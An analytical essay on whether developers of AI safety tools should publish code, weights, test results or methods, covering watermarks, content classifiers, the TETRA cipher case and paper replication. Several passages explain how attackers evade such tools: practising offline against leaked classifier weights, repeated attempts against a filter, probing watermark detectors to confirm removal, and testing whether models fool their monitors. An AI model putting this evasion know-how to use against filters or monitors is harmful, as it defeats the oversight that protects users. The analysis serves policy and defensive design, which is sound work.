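Google was able to separate the public and secret parts of SynthID-Text more cleanly. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole algorithm. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word, at random from a weighted list. SynthID-Text draws several candidates from that list and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a function assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1, and the candidate with the higher number wins,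 with ties broken at random. The numbers look random, but anyone who has the secret key and the few tokens before the choice can recalculate them.

To detect the mark, a program recalculates the numbers for the tokens that appear in a text and takes the average:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) is the 0 or 1 that token xₜ received in round l. The seed rₜ comes from the key and the preceding tokens. Unmarked text scores about one half on average. When two different candidates meet in the first round, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, so marked text tends to score higher. The result is clearer for longer texts.

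Only the SynthID key, a list of random whole numbers, needs to be secret. Google's developer documentation, *SynthID*, recommends storing each configuration privately because others could otherwise easily replicate the watermark. Any developer can therefore use the public code with its own keys. Google DeepMind (2024) said it was bringing the technology to other developers to help prevent widespread misuse of AI-generated content, and Google's *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* invited the open-source community to extend the technology's reach. Wider adoption matters because a watermark cannot identify text from a model that never applied one.

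Google was less open with its evidence that the watermark does not harm text quality. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the share of positive ratings for marked and unmarked text differed by 0.01%. Dathathri and colleagues published data from a smaller test, in which people compared an open model's answers to 3,000 questions, so that outsiders could reproduce the evaluation. The smaller test supports the method, but Google did not release the ratings data from the live Gemini test.

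SynthID-Image is harder to separate into parts to publish and parts to keep secret. One neural network, the encoder, adds an invisible mark to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, checks for it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains the training objective and the trade-offs, and reports that Google had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames. But the published test results are for SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. After common edits such as cropping and compression, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while the best competing method detected about 91%. These figures do not directly show how well the version Google uses on its own images performs.

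Gowal and colleagues say that internal use leaves attackers the least to work with, and that opening one model could put related models at risk. They do not say outright why Google kept the trained models closed, and they note that the design would allow an open release. An encoder is also hard to replace once billions of pictures carry its mark, whereas Google can update a decoder at any time. That probably makes an early release look riskier for images than for text, where each developer can choose new keys.

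In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone without publishing the models. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a standalone platform for content from Google and its industry partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) says that it checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that for more than a year before the release only selected testers could use it. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it bars bulk queries. The public can therefore test individual files but not run the large experiments needed to measure error rates properly.

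OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. The models apply whatever policy a developer supplies, so a gaming forum and a medical website can set different rules without retraining them. This also makes the weights less sensitive, because they do not contain one company's fixed rules about what content is allowed. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a nonprofit founded in 2025 to build and maintain free safety tools. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Such an organisation can take on some of the support work that would otherwise discourage a company from releasing code.

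PhotoDNA and PDQ do nearly the same job, but Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's full algorithm confidential, while Meta published PDQ's code so that anyone could use it. Microsoft lets approved organisations use PhotoDNA for free, so lost sales are unlikely to explain its secrecy. PhotoDNA also became widely used, so a tool doesn't need open code to be adopted.

### Why companies hesitate to publish stress-test results

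A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make a safeguard fail, and its results are among the most useful things a developer could publish. In their April 2026 paper on models that companies use internally, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues ask developers to disclose, for example, whether they have tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. They acknowledge that describing safeguards in detail is a security risk and that accounts of internal use could reveal valuable working methods to rivals. A poor test result could also damage a developer's reputation by suggesting that its safeguards are inadequate.

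Fear of embarrassment can affect what developers test as well as what they publish. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who expect to disclose what they find about their internal governance may avoid looking too closely. The same could happen with stress tests, so a strict duty to publish every failure might lead to fewer known failures without making anything safer.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies share details of their safeguards in general only with trusted outsiders or regulators, which would limit public embarrassment. Companies could also delay some sensitive disclosures. A regulator might still conclude that a company's safeguards are too weak, but Charnock and colleagues argue that finding weaknesses early is worth this risk. They base their argument on reasoning and published examples, not on a survey of what companies fear most, and they do not estimate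 the staff time and money involved.

Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in its 2025 filters, but in the paper that introduced the improved version, when the results made the new system look better. If other companies also publish mainly favourable or outdated results, published tests will overstate how well current safeguards work.

Rules that apply to every large developer could reduce this problem, because a candid company's competitors would have to disclose information too. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) supports SB 53 partly because companies could otherwise quietly abandon their commitments as competition grows. Anthropic also wants transparency rules that do not prescribe particular technical approaches. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it also leaves companies like Anthropic largely free to choose how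 much detail to publish.

### The incentive argument

The main economic argument for publishing a method while withholding the code has four premises:

1. Safety tools are costly to build.
2. If rivals could freely copy a tool, its developer would lose the return on that investment.
3. What rivals copy is the code, weights and data, more than the published method.
4. Without a return, developers would build fewer safety tools.

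If all four are true, a right to withhold code gives the public more safety tools than a duty to publish it would.

Costs vary a great deal. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. SynthID-Text requires no additional training of the language model. Much of the cost of a good filter seems to come from testing and updating it rather than writing the code. A rival that copied Tollgate today would still have to pay to update its copy next year or copy Tollgate again.

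Henkel's survey only weakly supports the claim that copying destroys the return. Many companies worried about competitors but still revealed about half of their useful code. *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006) uses a model of two competing firms to explain why they share voluntarily. In a related paper, Henkel assumes that each firm needs two complementary technologies whose importance differs between firms. In that case, compulsory sharing can lead to better products and higher profits than secrecy, roughly because each firm can concentrate on the technology it needs most and benefit from its rival's work on the other.

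If one company mainly needs a filter for chemical weapons and another mainly needs one for self-harm, each could gain by sharing its speciality. Two companies selling the same filter to the same banks have much less to gain. Copying is therefore a serious threat to Tollgate's company, which has one product, but a minor threat to a company that earns its money from a chatbot and uses filters to protect it.

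Rivals can also take ideas from papers, which weakens the premise about what they copy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI already used a first filter that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, and compares its own probe with a closely related design from other researchers. If a competent rival can rebuild Tollgate from the paper in a month, keeping the code secret protects little. Secrecy protects more if the rival can't, but the paper is then less useful to anyone trying to check the method. A developer therefore cannot claim both that its paper tells outsiders everything they need and that its secret code contains most of the tool's value.

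By this argument, training data often deserves more protection than code, because examples from human testers are slow and expensive to collect. Synthetic examples are easier to replace, especially when the developer has published the policy that generated them.

The strongest objection is to the prediction that developers would build fewer tools without a financial return. Large developers often pay for safety tools out of other revenue. Anthropic built its filters to meet its own safety commitments, and Google needs a watermark for its own image generators. Microsoft gave away PhotoDNA, Meta gave away PDQ, and OpenAI gave away gpt-oss-safeguard. None of these companies depends on selling these tools, so losing exclusive use of the code would probably not have stopped them from building them.

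Still, if only large AI companies paid for safety tools, they would tend to build what suits their own products, and they could stop when their priorities changed. Smaller vendors may serve customers that the large companies neglect. Many makers of compliance tools, such as age estimators or forensic scoring programs, have no chatbot or advertising business to cover their costs. The incentive argument for secrecy is strongest for these makers, but the people their tools judge often have the greatest need to see how the tools work.

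Another reply is that safety tools become more valuable when companies share them. A fingerprint made with PDQ cannot be compared directly with one made with PhotoDNA, so platforms benefit from using a common system. A watermark detector is also more useful if it recognises marks from several companies. But companies can sometimes share a tool without publishing it, as Google has done with its detector. They can license a closed tool to one another, as long as they trust its owner to keep it running and fix its faults.

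None of this gives a company much reason to hide how well its tool performs, since a rival cannot sell Tollgate's error rate. Even if the company keeps the detailed results secret, it can publish broad figures without exposing the code, weights and data that the incentive argument is about.

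## Whether secrecy makes a safety tool harder to defeat

Developers who withhold part of a safety tool often say that publishing it would help attackers. Computer security experts have long distrusted that reasoning, and the field's best-known rule is that a system should stay secure even when attackers know exactly how it works.

### The principle of open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience (translation from *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*). Another is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. A key is a short piece of secret information, such as a number, that a cipher uses to scramble a message.

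The two requirements belong together. An army can replace a captured key the same evening, but if its security depends on hiding the cipher itself, a single captured manual means designing a new cipher and teaching it to every unit. Kerckhoffs said that designers should assume the enemy would learn their ciphers, not that armies should publish them.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended the idea to computers and called it open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

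Keeping a key secret does little harm because a key is usually a random number, with nothing in it to review. Anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so an 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰ of them, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A mechanism is more complicated, is the same in every copy, and may contain mistakes its designers overlooked.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make its weaknesses harder to find. But they object to making secrecy the main protection, because that gives a false sense of safety and discourages the scrutiny that would improve the design.

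### The argument for secrecy

The security argument for keeping a tool's design secret has four premises:

1. Attackers will not learn the design unless the developer publishes it.
2. Knowing the design would help them substantially.
3. Outside reviewers would find few flaws that the developer had missed.
4. The developer could not quickly repair the flaws they did find.

Publishing a safety tool's design does serious harm only if attackers would not otherwise learn the design and would gain a lot from it. Publication brings little benefit if reviewers find few flaws or the developer cannot fix them.

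*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) also compares how much disclosure helps each side. The model has four cases, shown here with an example of each.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: a cipher that many companies use |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw that has no fix yet |

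In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire explains why armies and programmers disagree about secrecy. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it. Attackers can repeatedly probe firewalls, ciphers and mass-market software with little effort and tell one another what they learn. A hidden camera stays useful longer because an intruder can come and go without discovering it. Defenders can also keep moving the pits, which makes attackers' old knowledge useless.

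When Tollgate blocks a request, the user sees the block and can reword the request. A monitor that flags suspicious requests to staff, with no visible response, gives the user less information about how to avoid detection.

Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argues that under fairly reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. If so, neither openness nor secrecy has a general advantage, and which is better for a particular tool depends on how that tool departs from those assumptions.

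Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against copying the disclosure practices of software security, where conditions favour openness. Attackers can often find a software flaw on their own, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. AI misuse more often exploits social habits. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can fix with a patch.

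Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open science and mainly concerns research that people could misuse directly, such as text generators. Part of their argument applies to safety tools, because knowledge of a defence can help someone get around it. They cite Grover, a system that both writes and detects fake news. When its developers used the detector to screen out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

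They also argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Which attackers these are depends on what the developer releases. A well-funded group could use Tollgate's paper to build an imitation to practise on. Someone working alone probably could not, but might be able to run downloaded weights.

*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article, separates these security reasons for secrecy from the wish to beat competitors. As a rough test for outsiders, if a developer withholds a layer whose disclosure would hardly help an attacker, the reason is more likely to be commercial rivalry.

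### The TETRA radio standard

TETRA is a two-way radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed in the 1990s. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies use it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret for more than 25 years, showing them only to approved parties who signed strict confidentiality agreements.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue, bought an ordinary Motorola radio and extracted the algorithms from it. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), reports five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One of the ciphers, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a single graphics card could try them all in under a minute.

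Secrecy hid the weakness in TEA1 from customers more effectively than from people who looked for it. The algorithm was deliberately made weak. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee in charge of TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that export rules had ruled out a stronger version. Manufacturers knew about the weakness, but the public did not. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had separately obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it.

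Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. That is weak evidence of safety, because an eavesdropper can decrypt TEA1 traffic without transmitting anything and so leaves no trace.

The case is also evidence against the premise that outsiders find little. Murgatroyd acknowledged that the researchers had found three vulnerabilities ETSI was not really aware of. He argued that, apart from the one in TEA1, the flaws were in the public protocol, not the secret algorithms. He was partly right, since anyone could have found one of the most serious flaws from public documents. But Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed system had discouraged researchers from looking. They also describe weaknesses in authentication and in the encryption of users' identities that became apparent only once they had the algorithms.

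Repair was slow, as a defender of secrecy would predict. Strengthening TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios, and moving a network to another cipher means updating or replacing every device. The researchers informed the Dutch national cybersecurity centre in December 2021, published in August 2023, and agreed to withhold one algorithm until December 2023. Users still benefited from learning about a flaw they could not repair, because they could add another layer of encryption or stop sending sensitive commands over the radio. An independent review in the 1990s could have warned buyers before they installed the equipment.

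ETSI had meanwhile designed three replacement ciphers and planned to keep those secret too, as governments had strongly recommended. Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* describes how criticism from customers, security experts and some of ETSI's own members led it to reconsider. In October 2023, the committee agreed by full consensus to publish all the algorithms, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and deal with flaws before widespread deployment. Other researchers have since published *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, which analyzes one of the older ciphers.

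Meijer and colleagues suggested end-to-end encryption, an extra layer that only the recipient can decrypt, but could not vouch for its security because the products were still proprietary. Two years later, Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the team had found flaws in that layer too.

TETRA is strong evidence against relying on a secret cipher once millions of radios contain it. It is weaker evidence against keeping a filter secret when the filter runs only on its developer's servers, where customers can't examine its code.

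### Watermarks and fingerprint lists

Among safety tools, open design best suits watermarks with a secret key, such as SynthID-Text. Knowing the published algorithm is not enough to forge Google's mark. It may help someone remove the mark, but the mark is a pattern in word choice, and thorough rewriting weakens it even if the writer doesn't know how it works. Publication therefore gives attackers only modest help, and it lets reviewers check the mathematics.

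But a leaked watermark key is harder to deal with than a leaked cipher key. Google could immediately start marking new text with a different key, but it would still need the old key to recognise text it had already marked. Anyone else with the old key could forge that mark, so a match would no longer be good evidence of where a text came from. Watermark detectors create another risk, because people can use them to test whether an edit has removed the mark. Swire describes this kind of repeated attack, and limits on bulk queries slow it down.

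PhotoDNA and PDQ compare images with fingerprints of known abuse material. A developer might hide the matching method or the list of fingerprints. The list is separate from the method, as a key is from a cipher, and reviewers can judge the method without it. Publishing the list could help offenders find out which of their pictures platforms already recognise.

The method for making fingerprints is a harder case. These systems accept near matches so that a cropped or compressed copy still counts as a match. Someone who has the method can check in private whether an altered picture would match the original, which is a substantial help in evading detection. Replacing a compromised method would also be slow. Organisations would have to calculate new fingerprints from the original images, which few of them are legally allowed to keep, and every platform would have to switch.

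Those are good reasons for Microsoft to keep PhotoDNA's algorithm confidential, but they depend on attackers not getting it some other way. That risk grows with every company that installs the software, as it did with TETRA radios. Meta gave up this protection to make PDQ available to smaller companies. It is difficult to tell which choice has prevented more abuse, because people who evade a match rarely leave a record of it. A developer that wants thousands of platforms to install its software should at least plan for a leak.

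### Why a learned classifier fits the principle badly

Open design assumes that a designer can separate the mechanism from a small secret. In a learned classifier like Tollgate's, the weights are the mechanism, because they determine which requests receive a high score. They are also what the company most wants to keep from attackers. Reviewers can learn from the published method how the company made the filter, but not which requests it misses.

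A classifier's weights are a poor substitute for a secret cipher key. A lecture slide on cypherpunks.ca restates Kerckhoffs's principle as a warning against relying on a secret that is hard or expensive to change. A new cipher key takes almost no effort to generate and is unrelated to the old one. A new classifier requires another training run, and if the company uses similar data, the new model will probably share many of the old one's blind spots. It is also impossible to calculate how many attempts it would take to defeat a classifier, as one can for guessing a random key.

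The company can change Tollgate's threshold in seconds, but there are few plausible values to guess, and every change alters the error rates.

Even so, there is a good security reason to keep the weights secret. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past Tollgate. An attacker who can make 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

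If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance of a success before it closes is about 14%:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, and attackers can also open new accounts. The rule would also punish innocent customers, since someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests can expect about five wrongful blocks. But the company can choose a better rule only while attackers have to practise on its servers, where it can watch them. Anyone with the weights can practise unobserved and without limit, then send only the request that works.

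Government testers jailbroke Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, so the premise that outsiders find few flaws is false for classifiers. The premise that repairs are slow is partly true. A company that hosts its filter can update it for every customer at once, which is easier than replacing police radios. However, a software patch often removes a flaw completely, while retraining a filter on the requests that got through may not block similar ones.

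For a hosted classifier, then, the argument is a good reason to keep the weights secret but not to refuse outside testing. Outsiders can test the classifier through ordinary accounts or under a confidentiality agreement. The argument is also a weak reason to hide the general method, because an attacker who reads that Tollgate uses a small language model to score requests from 0 to 1 still does not know which wording will score below 0.7.

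### What AI developers can borrow from computer security

Hall and colleagues first recommend that developers state clearly what a system does not protect against, though they do not ask them to disclose every detail. They find that AI research is better at describing what its models can guarantee than at describing the limits of those guarantees. A good threat model for Tollgate would let a customer work out whether the filter covers requests in Swahili or requests spread over several conversations.

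They also want AI companies to welcome reports of flaws. Companies once frequently threatened security researchers with legal action, and some still do, but many now pay for such reports. Researchers usually tell the developer privately first and publish after a delay. The terms of service of many AI products still prohibit or discourage the testing needed to find flaws. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find.

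Most users will never read a threat model or a cipher design, but Hall and colleagues argue that these users still benefit when specialists can examine the systems everyone depends on, much as people rely on building standards without studying engineering. This argument supports giving specialists access to safety tools, but not necessarily giving everyone the weights.

Hall and colleagues' comparison is less convincing on misuse. They point out that security researchers have defended encrypted messaging, even though criminals use it, because the same encryption protects journalists and dissidents. But an attacker who downloads a filter's weights may only want to study how to get past the filter. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the parallels are limited and that the answer depends on context.

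They think the comparison also weakens when it comes to training data. In most security systems, private data is largely separate from the design, so a company can publish the design and protect the data. In AI, the data shapes how the model behaves, and reviewers cannot fully understand the model without it. The data may also contain personal information, which makes flaws harder to report. If a model outputs memorised data, a researcher may need to tell the developer, the data's owner, the person it describes, or all of them, and their interests may conflict.

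Once people know which metrics developers use to train and judge AI systems, they may start to game them, which makes the metrics less informative. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this problem in security research. If Tollgate's company published its test questions, its own engineers or a rival's could tune a filter to pass them without improving it on real traffic. To prevent this without hiding the whole test, the company could publish how it chooses the questions and scores the answers, but keep the current questions secret and replace them regularly, as it would a key.

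## Whether a published design can be rebuilt without the code

When a developer publishes a method but keeps the code private, outsiders can still try to check the soundness claim, that the method would work if built as described. They can catch some mistakes by reading the paper, but many methods that look reasonable on the page fail in practice. Building the method from the paper is a more convincing check, provided the paper includes every important detail.

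### Scientists who could not build a laser from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of this problem, examines a case from physics. In 1968, a Canadian defence laboratory built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other laboratories had been trying to do. It kept the device secret for two years, then announced it as the TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

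Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about.

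Complete candour would not have solved the problem, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. The shape of the electrodes mattered less than the instructions suggested. One laboratory could not machine them to the curves in the equations it had received. Another filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

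Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists hold but do not state explicitly, and that others can gain only through social interaction. Lacking it can delay a replication. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long sapphire keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked the Russians' unwritten know-how.

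Software should suffer less from this problem, since building it doesn't require manual work such as filing an electrode. Code also records many details that its developers never thought to mention. Suppose the engineers behind Tollgate, the invented filter, always delete near-duplicate training examples. They might leave this step out of the paper because it seems obvious, but the code would include it. A company that withholds its code therefore also withholds details that it does not know are important.

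### One programmer and 255 papers

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports his attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as successful if he could confirm at least 75% of the paper's claims with his own code, allowing for some differences in scale. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a reported 700-fold one. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

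He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them went with success.

| Feature | Relationship with success |
|---|---|
| Number of readings needed before he could write the program | Fewer readings, more success; he never failed with a paper that needed only one |
| Authors answered his questions | 22 successes in 26 attempts, against 1 in 24 when they did not answer |
| Paper stated its settings, or how the authors chose them | More success |
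| Pseudocode | More success with very detailed pseudocode or none, less with a terse list of steps |
| Equations per page | More equations, less success |
| Method needed a cluster of computers | No successes |
| Authors had released their code | No significant relationship |
| Year of publication | No significant relationship |

Raff deliberately avoided using released code, so the result for released code suggests only that papers released with code are neither easier nor harder to work from, not that the code is useless.

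Raff was strikingly more successful when authors answered him, but this may exaggerate the value of an answer. Authors who reply to strangers may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply might have motivated him to keep trying. Still, he often asked about the kinds of detail he believed had caused his failures, such as an ambiguous symbol, a missing step or an unstated setting. A company could answer such questions with little effort while keeping its code secret, and Tollgate's company should probably do so if it wants people to believe its paper.

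The 63.5% is a rough guide at best. One person made all the attempts and chose papers that interested him, often because he wanted the methods for his own software library. Some of the methods were well known and already explained in other people's lecture notes. He did not record why each attempt failed, so his list of causes comes from memory. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. One success took four and a half years of intermittent work, and he might have managed some of the failures with more time. His poor record with computer clusters suggests that a safeguard trained into a very large model would be hard to rebuild, but this is less of a concern for a small separate filter like Tollgate.

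### The dispute over Google's breast-screening system

In 2020, Google Health published a paper in *Nature* claiming that its system detected breast cancer more accurately than radiologists did. Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the University of Toronto and dozens of other researchers objected in the same journal that nobody could reproduce the result. According to The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research*, Google had named the software it used but released neither the trained model nor basic settings, such as the size of each training update and the number of passes through the data. Haibe-Kains compared this to listing a cake's ingredients without the amounts.

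Developers often enlarge a set of medical images by adding altered copies. Google did not fully explain how it had done so, which could have hidden an error. VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say* reports the critics' concern that the same patient might have appeared several times and biased the results. MIT CSAIL's *Op-ed* quotes them as calling the actual training code "essential for research reproducibility".

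Google replied that the missing details were "of scant scientific value and limited utility to researchers outside our organization". It said keeping the model closed would support future innovation, and that it had withheld some data to protect patients' privacy.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold scans, but it does not explain why Google left out the training settings. Google may be right that its settings would be little use to a hospital building a different system, but someone trying to check Google's result needs them much more. Unstated settings were among the main reasons Raff gave for his failures.

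The critics also suggested, as a compromise on the private data, that Google could have published each patient's correct diagnosis and the model's prediction without the scan, so that outsiders could calculate their own statistics. Tollgate's company could likewise publish the score and correct label for every test question without the question itself. Readers could then recalculate the 95% and the 0.5%, and see how both would change at a different threshold. They would still have to trust that the questions were realistic and the scores genuine.

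### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with pseudocode but no code. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and restricted which molecules they could enter. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that one of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, repeatedly asked for the code and never received it.

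Dunbrack and others wrote a protest letter that more than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. They argued that the website's limits made it impossible to test some of the AlphaFold 3 paper's main claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort".

Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, answered that the journal allows exceptions to its code policy after considering factors such as biosecurity, and that pseudocode can support reproducibility when authors withhold code. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* says that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. The company's stated reason was commercial. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* explains that DeepMind wanted to balance researchers' access against its business interests, since its sister company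 Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

One reasonable defence of *Nature*'s decision is that DeepMind might have published less, or nothing, if journals had insisted on code. Several readers of Retraction Watch made versions of this argument. Other teams later rebuilt the model, which gives the argument some support.

DeepMind soon doubled the daily limit and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code in November 2024, for non-commercial use only. By then, the first rebuilt versions had appeared. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that scientists must apply for the weights, which DeepMind grants at its "sole discretion".

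| Date | Release | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the company Chai Discovery | 4 |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from a laboratory at MIT | 6 |
| November 2024 | DeepMind's own code | 6 |
| January 2025 | Protenix, from ByteDance | 8 |
| October 2025 | A preview of OpenFold3, from a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University | 17 |
| February 2026 | Protenix-v1, from ByteDance | 21 |

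The rebuilt models are good evidence that DeepMind's method works. *Protenix*, ByteDance's report on the first version of its model, describes state-of-the-art results on several standard tests. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) says that ByteDance presents Protenix-v1 as the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 with the same training cutoff, model size and computing budget. The AlphaFold 3 paper and its pseudocode gave well-funded specialists enough information to start rebuilding the model.

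But rebuilding without the code was expensive, and several teams repeated work that DeepMind had already done. According to Understanding AI, OpenFold used donated computing power worth about $17 million, most of it to recreate training data, so releasing the code alone would not have saved that money.

The withheld details also left scientists less certain about the original results. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* quotes Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the protest letter, as saying that other teams had "gotten close, but not super precise". If a rebuilt model does slightly worse than the original, the paper may have overstated its results or the rebuilders may have missed a detail. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, attributes such gaps to tricks and settings that the creators know but that aren't in the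 code or the supplementary information. The OpenFold team could study DeepMind's code by then, so even published code does not contain everything rebuilders need.

Tollgate would be easier to build again than AlphaFold 3, because its model is small and a larger language model can generate the training examples. But the rebuilt version would be harder to check. Protein researchers share public databases and standard tests, whereas Tollgate's company keeps its test questions secret. If a team's rebuilt filter blocked 88% of forbidden requests in the team's own test, the team could not tell whether its filter was worse than the original or its questions were harder.

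### AI agents that rebuild papers

Much of the cost of replication is skilled labour, which AI agents could make far cheaper. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and had them rebuild the results from scratch. With help from the papers' authors, they divided the work into 8,316 small, separately graded tasks. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. Agents earned credit for completing parts of a replication, so this score is not the share of papers replicated. The agents did not outperform the machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the same papers.

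Those tests date from April 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 21% is a poor guide to what agents could do at the end of 2026. Research has continued with papers such as *ReproAgent* (2026), on turning papers into code, and *RECLAIM* (2026), on whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. *RECLAIM* cites a work on recovering tacit knowledge for automated reproduction, so the problem that Collins found among laser builders persists.

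*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades an agent's code without running it or checking the results. A high score shows that the agent understood the paper well enough to write a plausible program. It is weak evidence for the soundness claim, because a program can follow a paper faithfully and still fail to produce the reported result.

### Easier to check and easier to copy

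Suppose an engineer would need six months to rebuild Tollgate from its paper, but an agent could do it in a weekend for a few hundred dollars. Far more people could then check the method, including customers, journalists and university groups that couldn't spare an engineer for that long.

Agents could also deal with some missing details by trying every plausible combination. If the paper leaves out five settings and each has four plausible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, more than any human team would try, but agents might test them all. If every combination performed badly, a missing setting would be a much less likely explanation for the failure. If some performed well, the best of the 1,024 filters may have done so partly by luck on a particular set of test questions, so the team should test it again on new ones.

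Everything that makes the method easier to check also makes it easier to copy. A competitor could use the same agent to rebuild the code in a weekend and start selling it. Trade secret law would not prevent this, and a court might decide that code an agent can easily recreate from the paper no longer qualifies as a trade secret.

Attackers would benefit as well, because even someone working alone could have an agent build an imitation of Tollgate to practise on. The imitation would be an imperfect guide to the real filter, since the two would be trained on different data and might miss different requests.

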